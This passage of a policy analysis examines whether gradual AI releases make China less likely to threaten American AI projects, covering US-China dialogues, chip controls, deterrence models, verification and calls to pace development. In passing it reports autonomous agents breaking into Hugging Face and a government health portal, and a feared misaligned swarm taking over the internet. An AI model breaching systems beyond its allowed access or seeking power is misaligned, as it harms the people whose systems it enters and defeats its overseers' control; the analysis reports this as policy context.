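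In July 2017, two months after DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player Ke Jie, China's cabinet published a plan to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030. AlphaGo's matches probably helped people who were already arguing for more investment in AI, but they are unlikely to have prompted the plan on their own. Governments rarely write such a plan in two months, and Chinese ministries had already published a more limited one in 2016.

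In a 2025 Columbia University dissertation quoted by Patell and Guest, Xiao found that Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, although DeepMind was a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company. This helps explain why AlphaGo, a Go-playing program with no military use, could matter to a government.

Patell and Guest use the finding to argue that a rival may fear the US government because of what American companies build, even if the two have little to do with each other. Rivals have some reason to link them, since in 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Officials who associate commercial models with the US government will probably become more watchful with each launch.

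The finding is limited evidence of what China's leaders think. Researchers writing about a foreign game program for a military audience have good reason to stress its military importance, and they do not make policy. AlphaGo also appeared before OpenAI began releasing models in stages, so the finding shows how some Chinese observers reacted before any series of releases could have made them less attentive.

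China's response to ChatGPT was mostly domestic. In February 2023, Beijing's city government promised to support companies building competitors. In April, slightly outside the three-month window, the national internet regulator published draft rules requiring AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". In these measures, officials treated ChatGPT as a commercial challenge and a censorship problem, not as a military danger.

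China had had a national plan since 2017, so it had less need to announce one, and a promise from a city government may be a stronger reaction than it looks. The United States had also restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT appeared, which gave China's leaders a separate reason to invest in their own AI.

### Washington and DeepSeek

The American reaction to DeepSeek-R1 was much louder. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, a week after the model's release. That loss is a poor measure of strategic alarm, since investors feared that cheaper models would need fewer Nvidia chips. The government's response is more informative. In April it restricted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, although officials had been considering this before R1 came out.

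Some people in Washington seem not to have recovered from the shock. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently tested months behind American ones, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or even winning. Several people told Qian that the United States should increase its lead so that it could then slow down. None had a clear answer when asked how large the lead would have to be. Qian concludes that anxiety about losing the race makes people overreact to selective evidence.

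This would be a good example of sensitisation if R1 had been a small step. R1 did not advance the frontier, but it was a large step compared with what American officials expected from a Chinese company. Their alarm may have been a reasonable response to learning that their lead was smaller than they had thought. Qian's evidence also comes from recent conversations and policy debates, which cannot show how much attitudes changed after R1.

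American policy has also moved in both directions since then. Washington allowed H20 sales to resume later in 2025, then approved the more powerful H200, and tightened controls again in November 2026. If it had simply become more sensitive to Chinese AI, it probably would not have relaxed its controls in between.

The reaction to V4 is difficult to isolate because by 2026 American officials were complaining about Chinese developers as a group. By May the White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent's warning about sanctions followed Kimi K3 in July. Officials may have got used to new DeepSeek models, or may have stopped treating each model as a separate event.

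### How Mythos revived the talks

Talks between the United States and China provide the clearest before-and-after comparison of Chinese reactions. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) traces them to a 2023 meeting near San Francisco, where Xi seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel for AI. But when officials met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to restrict a technology as "a trap".

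The United States and China agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it did not seem very interested. That changed in the weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Officials told the newspaper that shared alarm in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. The officials appear to have been American, so their account is better evidence of alarm in Washington than in Beijing.

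Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing that May. China's foreign ministry later confirmed that they had agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. Bessent said its aims would include keeping the most powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. The two governments share this interest, whichever has the better AI.

The United States and China went further in September, when Xi visited Washington three weeks after Astra's release. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The dialogue was to meet by November, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reported.

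The two sides described the agreement differently. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that days later China's foreign ministry spokesman was still calling the agreement an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi was more measured and spoke of keeping AI under human control.

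### What the incident channel would cover

Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal with accidents and attacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to use it. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

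Such a channel would not require either government to report that one of its companies had built a much stronger model. It could help prevent a war over a runaway AI agent but would do little to establish a red line around intelligence recursion. China could use it to warn about American progress, but it could also do that through an embassy.

Bessent said on 10 November that the US-China AI dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the two governments expected to share good practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". If they shared details, each might learn something about the other's unreleased models, but they would probably compare only general methods, because neither wants to reveal what its best systems can do.

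Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks. The Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was less specific. In it, Xi told Trump they should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

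By late November, neither government had explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also had to decide which operations count as major. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

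### Which prediction fits better?

The comparison between Mythos and Astra fits habituation best. Mythos seems to have revived high-level talks within weeks. Astra was the first model that OpenAI declared Critical in cybersecurity, and far more people could use it, but it does not appear to have prompted a separate Chinese initiative. This could be a weaker reaction to an advance of similar or greater importance.

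There are good reasons to doubt this interpretation. The governments had already agreed in May to hold talks, so they had less left to propose in September. China may have raised Astra in private. The incident channel also has a more obvious cause than Astra's release. In July nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These events made an emergency channel look useful, whatever anyone thought of new products.

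Chinese officials dismissed runaway AI as theoretical in 2024 but agreed to talks about it in 2026. They could have changed their minds without sensitisation, because the danger itself had grown. Mythos was much better than the models of 2024 at finding serious software flaws by itself. Trump's wish for a successful visit to Beijing may also have helped bring about the talks.

The table therefore shows no consistent trend in either direction. It covers only six AI systems, and the two governments have different political systems and means of responding. The United States has also changed presidents several times since 2016, so some of its policy changes may be due more to who was in office than to the models. If even one private warning from Beijing became public, it could completely change the interpretation of China's reactions.

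It is still unclear why China has not threatened American AI projects. The ten-release example showed that a government can grow more worried and still do nothing, but China may also have had other reasons.

### Expecting to catch up

A government that expects to match an American model within months has little reason to risk a war over it. Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the United States has an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. Delaney adds that theft could keep the gap small even after AI begins to speed up research.

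Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the frontier by about four months. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this lag is a rough guide to China's position, although Chinese companies may have better unreleased models. At the index's usual pace of 14 points a year, a four-month lag is about 5 points, which is less than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

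A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November may soon test this explanation. It restricts certain overseas data centres from renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators that already do so need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, might not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said that losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

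If these limits increased China's lag from four months to ten, the gap would grow from about 5 points to nearly 12 at the same pace of progress. That should alarm China more if it has stayed calm because it expects to catch up, even if American companies keep releasing models in small steps. The wider gap should matter much less if China has stayed calm because it is used to new releases.

Chinese commentators are already preparing readers for a lasting gap with the United States. In Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, the telecoms expert Xiang Ligang says the gap could last "for quite some time", but that China could equal or surpass the United States in making useful AI affordable. State media would play down a contest that China is losing. But if officials sincerely believe that cheap, widespread AI matters more than the best model, they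 have less reason to threaten anyone over frontier models.

### Doubting that a decisive lead is coming

China may also be calm because its leaders share the scepticism Delaney noted about whether language models will lead to superintelligence. The Chinese delegation's attitude in Switzerland fits this explanation, though the delegates may have been sceptical partly because they suspected the Americans' motives.

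Patell and Guest point out that a rival may be uncertain whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. The rival may also expect any such advantage to be temporary.

These doubts multiply. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival refrains from preventive war if

p ≤ c/V

where V is what the rival would lose if the leader exploited its advantage, c is what the rival would lose in a preventive war, and p is the chance that a leader who seems restrained turns aggressive. The model takes the leader's advantage for granted. If p is extended to cover the other two doubts, a rival that considers each of the three conditions 50 percent likely, given the ones before it, arrives at a p of only 12.5 percent. If V is 100 units, preventive war makes sense only if the rival would lose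 less than 12.5 units by it. A war against a nuclear power would probably be far worse than that.

New models could change this calculation without producing a visible response. If each probability rose to 70 percent, p would be about 34 percent. The rival would be nearly three times as worried as before, but it still would not attack if it expected to lose 50 units in a war.

Some people in China's military are clearly thinking about how AGI would affect warfare. In January 2025 PLA Daily, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, published a full-page article on the subject by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng. The article received little sustained attention in the West, according to *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2026). It is some evidence that the idea of a military transformation has reached Beijing, though one newspaper article is not government policy.

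Xi's repeated calls for human control also don't show whether he believes an American government in full control of its AI could dominate China. He may only be worried that AI will escape from its developers, which is the fear that the public agreements of 2026 mostly address.

### Avoiding a wider conflict

Fear of escalation is a good explanation for the absence of attacks. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less extreme if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. China's restraint in peacetime is therefore a poor guide to what it would do in a war, whatever effect the releases have had.

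This explanation works less well for the absence of threats, because making a threat is much safer than carrying one out. China does threaten the United States over other technology disputes. In November its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures against the new chip rules, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China had suspended its ban on exports of gallium and other critical minerals to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire at the end of that month.

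The chip rules were a deliberate act of the US government that harmed particular Chinese companies, and China could demand their reversal. The launch of an OpenAI model is harder to oppose in this way because a private company released it, the harm to China is uncertain, and it is unclear what the US government would have to do to satisfy China. China's willingness to threaten retaliation over chips suggests that it has not become passive in general.

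Xi preferred friendliness to retaliation, even on chips, when Trump came to Shenzhen. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option" for preventing further restrictions, and said that new Chinese controls on rare earths would destroy the trade truce. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip rules to test the two countries' improved relations. A Chinese threat against American data centres would have endangered a relationship that Beijing was working hard to protect.

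The American rules also had causes unrelated to any new model. They appeared during a scandal in which Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. The rules are therefore not clear evidence that Chinese releases had made Washington more sensitive.

### Competing instead of threatening

A government can react strongly to a rival's AI without making threats. The United States controls the supply of the best chips, so it can slow Chinese developers with export rules. China has no comparable leverage over American laboratories, but it can expand its own programme.

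China's armed forces have been adopting Chinese models. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that DeepSeek featured prominently in the military's public procurement notices for AI, though these were few on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices of all kinds a day. Researchers at military institutions also frequently discuss ways to use such models, and some trials have begun. American officials who see DeepSeek as part of Chinese state power therefore have some evidence for that view, as did Chinese researchers who saw Google as part of American state power.

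China is also trying to reduce its dependence on American chips. Software developers have adapted DeepSeek's V4-Pro to run on several Huawei processors, and China's largest chip manufacturer increased its monthly capacity by about 10 percent in the year to September, according to Global Times. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200 chips because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was "probably many years behind." Triolo was more cautious, saying that the Chinese chip industry still struggled to supply enough computing power for training and that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether its systems could support long training runs.

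This activity suggests that China's government is still paying attention, but it doesn't show that China remains willing to sabotage American projects. A rival with a promising programme of its own has an alternative to sabotage, so its threat may weaken even as it works harder to compete. It also has more to lose, because the United States could retaliate against its data centres.

### How a public release helps a rival follow

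The rival's developers can learn from public releases. A successful model shows that an approach works, which can save them from expensive dead ends, and they can test the model to find out what they still need to match. If the model's developer publishes the weights, as DeepSeek did, other companies can run and modify it themselves.

They can also copy some abilities by distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. The stronger model's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful because it shows how to reach an answer, and OpenAI tries to keep it hidden. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract this reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA. In September Anthropic said it had stopped unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot.

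These accusations come from competitors with a commercial interest in stopping distillation. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's improvements and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture. Neither side has published enough to show how much of the progress came from copying.

Chan told VOA that distillation mainly helps with *post-training*, in which a developer refines how a finished base model performs particular tasks. Building the base model, called *pretraining*, requires far more computing power. He therefore expected measures against distillation to slow minor updates soon, and limits on computing power to do more damage to the next generation of models.

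The effect on the gap could still be large. Suppose the leader improves by 14 points a year, and a rival that depends on copying can match any public model four months after its release. If the leader releases every model immediately, the rival stays about 5 points behind. If the leader keeps each model private for a year before releasing it, the rival is 16 months behind, or nearly 19 points. A rival that stayed calm in the first case would be responding to a smaller danger. Even if it were watching closely, it would have no reason to treat the leader's next release as the start of a decisive lead.

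Outsiders could not copy Mythos Preview in this way, because Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. The alarm it reportedly caused in Beijing fits the idea that rivals worry more about models they cannot study. But its ability to find software flaws would probably have alarmed foreign governments even if it had been publicly available.

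## Would weaker threats be good or bad, and what could change them?

If gradual releases made China less willing to interfere with American AI projects, some people would regret it and others would be relieved. Delaney compares three outcomes that help explain why: threats of sabotage might escalate into nuclear war, they might push the United States and China into a long joint slowdown, or China might do nothing while the United States races to superintelligence alone.

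People rank these outcomes differently because they disagree about how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help with alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the United States.

Suppose someone values a good future under American dominance at 100 and a good shared future at 80. Suppose they also think researchers have a 40 percent chance of solving alignment in a race and a 70 percent chance in a slowdown. The race is then worth 40 and the slowdown 56. If a nuclear war is worth zero, and threats otherwise always produce a slowdown, this person should want strong threats as long as the risk of war is below about 29 percent. If a nuclear war is worth minus 100, the limit falls to about 10 percent. If they instead thought researchers had a 60 percent chance of solving alignment in a race,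 they should prefer the race at any risk of war.

### Threats as a brake on a race

*Against racing to AGI* suggests why weaker threats could encourage a race. Supporters of racing see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. With these scores, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.

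The paper argues for lowering the score for a mutual race to 1, because haste makes catastrophes more likely, and the score for racing alone to 3, because the first state to build AGI may not be able to dominate the others. Rivals could, for example, sabotage or attack its project. With these scores, a state whose rival holds back does equally well by racing or holding back. If rivals became less willing to interfere, racing alone would be worth more, and that state would do better by racing. A state that expected its rival to race would still race, since it would score 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

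Holding back also gives safety researchers more time. If racing makes AI development twice as fast, they have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that wary states are unlikely to agree to stop developing AI unless they can detect and block violations. They see threats of sabotage as a way to get such agreements started. If rivals lost the will to interfere, the United States would have less reason to negotiate.

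### The case for letting threats fade

Mazarr would prefer each country to promise not to attack the other's AI projects. He thinks the superpowers avoided war with each other during the Cold War because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. He would reinforce the promises with better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and AI infrastructure that can survive an attack. He expects gradual progress to calm leaders, which he would see as an advantage.

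Delaney suggests that people who want threats to work might build data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Mazarr would instead harden and disperse them. Mazarr has the stronger case on security, because a data centre that is easy for China to sabotage may also be easy for criminals to steal from.

*Against racing to AGI* leaves open whether a race or a deterrence regime would carry the greater risk of nuclear escalation. It warns that deterrence may encourage states to train AI systems to defeat an adversary, which could make the systems more likely to seek power. A slowdown forced by threats could therefore be less safe than one both countries want.

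### Calm followed by alarm

Even people who dislike threats of sabotage can worry about the way they weaken. Mazarr accepts that leaders could lose their calm if a single profound threshold made them fear strategic defeat. A rival that had ignored every smaller advance would then have little time to try mild responses first.

Those mild responses may also have stopped working. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a well-funded project could fix its software flaws with large numbers of AIs and catch saboteurs with better surveillance. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage no longer worked by the time a government first became alarmed, it might have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing.

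Much depends on whether the rival's will to act and the leader's fear of it weaken together:

| Would the rival act? | Does the leader expect it to? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The leader slows down or negotiates |
| Yes | No | The leader races and the rival attacks |
| No | Yes | The leader slows down for as long as the bluff works |
| No | No | The leader races without interference |

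An attack happens only when the rival is willing to attack and the leader does not expect it to. So even people who would be glad to see MAIM fail should want both governments to know that it has failed.

### Earlier red lines on chips and computing power

In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis would draw the red line around chip-making or large data centres to deter advanced AI development altogether. A foreign government can count chips and data centres without knowing what the latest model can do, so a series of mild product launches would not affect its judgement. He accepts that people would have to wait longer for some of AI's other benefits.

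Developers who increased computing power gradually would still reach a fixed limit on it, but better algorithms would weaken that limit. Suppose the computing power needed for a given result halves every year. After three years, the same limit would allow results that once needed eight times as much computing power. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and could disagree over each reduction.

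An early line is also harder to defend with a credible threat, because a government would have to risk war over a half-built data centre, years before anyone could use it to dominate the world. The leader may reasonably doubt that the government would take that risk.

### Measuring from a fixed baseline

A rival could compare each model with a fixed starting point instead of the model before it. No government or researcher appears to have proposed this as a policy for AI deterrence, but *Against racing to AGI* gives a reason to consider it. If capability rises through numbered levels, moving from level 29 to level 30 may not give the leader a decisive advantage. Its advantage may come from being at level 30 while its competitor is at level 15.

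This suggests measuring the gap between the two countries' AI capabilities as well as the leader's total progress. Suppose both start at level 10 and the leader later reaches level 30. The leader has advanced 20 levels either way, but its lead is 2 levels if the rival has reached level 28 and 15 levels if the rival has reached level 15. The gap is the better warning that one country may dominate the other. Developers could still lose control of an AI when both countries have equally powerful systems, so total progress is the better warning of that danger.

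A weakness of a limit on the gap is that the United States could cross it without doing anything new, if a Chinese training run failed. China could also close the gap by speeding up, which would intensify the race.

Both measures need a scale whose scores mean the same thing for years. Epoch AI has already changed the statistical method behind its index. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A rival could still use a baseline to keep its own officials alert, because the other side would not have to accept the figures.

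### Inspection and verification

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to check each other's AI projects directly, for example by verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. They argue that such checks would let states commit to red lines well before an intelligence recursion, and enforce more detailed limits than they could by relying on spies.

Inspectors could be especially useful when AI advances in small steps. Each month, they might record how much of a laboratory's research was done by AI without human help, which foreign analysts cannot learn by testing its products. They would notice an acceleration even if the laboratory released nothing.

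Patell and Guest explain why verification is difficult. A rival has to know that the systems it can inspect are not dangerous and that no dangerous system exists elsewhere. Ruling out a hidden system might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Companies would also want to protect information that could help competitors. And anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo much of its safety training, so inspectors who examine a model in January may learn little about what it will do in February.

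Even a perfect inspection would not oblige anyone to act on the results. *Against racing to AGI* notes that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing limits strictly enough to stop a state from racing ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept verification. If that threat has already faded, it is less likely to persuade states to accept inspections.

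### Demonstrated restraint

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could try to make threats less necessary by convincing its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. If China believed this, it would have less reason to attack, whether American AI advanced in small or large steps, and it would not need to identify which step was decisive.

But the way the United States behaves today may be weak evidence of how it would behave after gaining such an advantage. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Other powerful countries currently constrain the United States, and its conduct may change once they no longer can. For the same reason, years of harmless releases should not reassure a rival very much. There is also a type shift problem, because new leaders may take office and existing ones may become more aggressive as dominance comes within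 reach.

A government can't solve this by making a sacrifice in advance to show that it is peaceful. Suppose an aggressive government expects to gain 40 units from exploiting its advantage. It would give up 5 units to look peaceful if that prevented an attack in the meantime. A peaceful government might make the same sacrifice, so a rival could not tell the two apart.

A penalty for breaking the promise could be more convincing. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host country could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. In the example, losing them would have to do more than 40 units of damage to deter an aggressive government. But a government with overwhelming power might recapture the chips, or be so rich by then that it no longer needed them.

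Less ambitious measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. Patell and Guest think several such measures together might be enough if rivals were already unsure that a decisive advantage was possible. They also warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons could alarm a rival government that had been calm, because it might take them as a sign that such weapons were coming.

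### What developers could disclose

Developers could warn governments before they release a model. The Decoder reports that Amodei has called for qualified outsiders to test models in four areas before release: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could then block a dangerous model, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

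This would mainly inform the developer's own government. A rival would benefit only if that government passed on the warning, perhaps through the new US-China dialogue. If every minor update came with a notice, foreign officials might get used to the notices as well. A short statement of the total change over the past two years would be more useful than another list of small improvements.

Reports on unreleased models would address the hidden gap more directly. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The evaluators had interviewed staff and seen test scores for unreleased models.

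In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Zvi explains that the unreleased models' scores made the acceleration much clearer. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. METR's estimate was still uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

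Outsiders could not check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both concerns are reasonable, but a rival government that distrusts Anthropic has to trust METR's judgement, and it may not trust an American organisation whose access depends on the company.

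### The 2026 calls to pace development

Two months before METR's report, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve AI more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what misaligned systems could do together. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

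Amodei proposed that companies take enough time to make each model safe, rather than halt development. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. His plan began with outside evaluators working inside each company. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek similar arrangements with authoritarian states.

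Anthropic has begun the part it could do alone. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving access similar to an employee's. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. METR's report on the speed of research came from a separate project that began earlier. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman promised to adopt embedded evaluators at OpenAI too. Companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

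The rest of the plan had made less progress by early December 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But no binding limit on the pace of American AI development was publicly known to be in force. Anthropic's reported six-week training delay was voluntary, and OpenAI's industry thresholds were only a proposal.

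A speed limit could help with gradual steps if evaluators applied it to unreleased models. Suppose a law allowed a company to improve by 14 points a year on an agreed index. A company whose internal models improved at twice that rate would break the law even if it released only small improvements. The limit would give foreign governments a recognisable violation to object to. A slow advance could still eventually become decisive, so a rival would still have to track total progress.

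Pacing could make matters worse if companies slowed only their releases. Elon Musk, who supported Amodei's call, thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Foreign governments would then see slower progress while unreleased models continued to improve. Amodei's proposal would instead slow the improvement of the models themselves.

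China also has reason to doubt that pacing would make it safer. Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If American progress slowed by a quarter and chip restrictions slowed Chinese progress by half, the American lead would still grow.

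Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Global Times saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from governing AI. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins." His remark probably confirmed Beijing's suspicions more than Amodei's promise of restraint eased them.

### The trouble with an announced trigger

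Many of these proposals would help a rival make its limit clearer, but this could backfire. Suppose China announces that it will sabotage any American company in which AI leads more than half of the research. Suppose also that outside evaluators publish each company's percentage every month. The United States now knows what China objects to, and both governments can see how close each company is to the limit.

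A company might respond by keeping the figure at 49 percent while running ten times as many research projects. AI would then lead almost ten times as much research as before without the company crossing the line. This is another example of the specification problem.

Now suppose several human researchers resign and the figure rises to 51 percent. China considers this a minor change that will do it 5 units of harm. An attack would prevent that harm but do China 20 units of harm in other ways, so without the announcement it would wait. After the announcement, however, doing nothing would suggest that its other warnings are empty. If China values that loss of reputation at 25 units, inaction would do it 30 units of harm in total, compared with 20 for attacking. It might therefore attack over a change that neither government considers important.

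A vaguer warning would leave China more freedom to wait, but the leader might then take more risks. China could instead attach a milder consequence to the number. At 50 percent, the company would have to admit international inspectors within a week, and China would threaten sabotage only if the company refused. A refusal is a deliberate act that both governments can recognise, unlike a drift from 49 to 51 percent. But the United States would have to accept the inspections in advance, and it may see little reason to if it no longer believes the threat.
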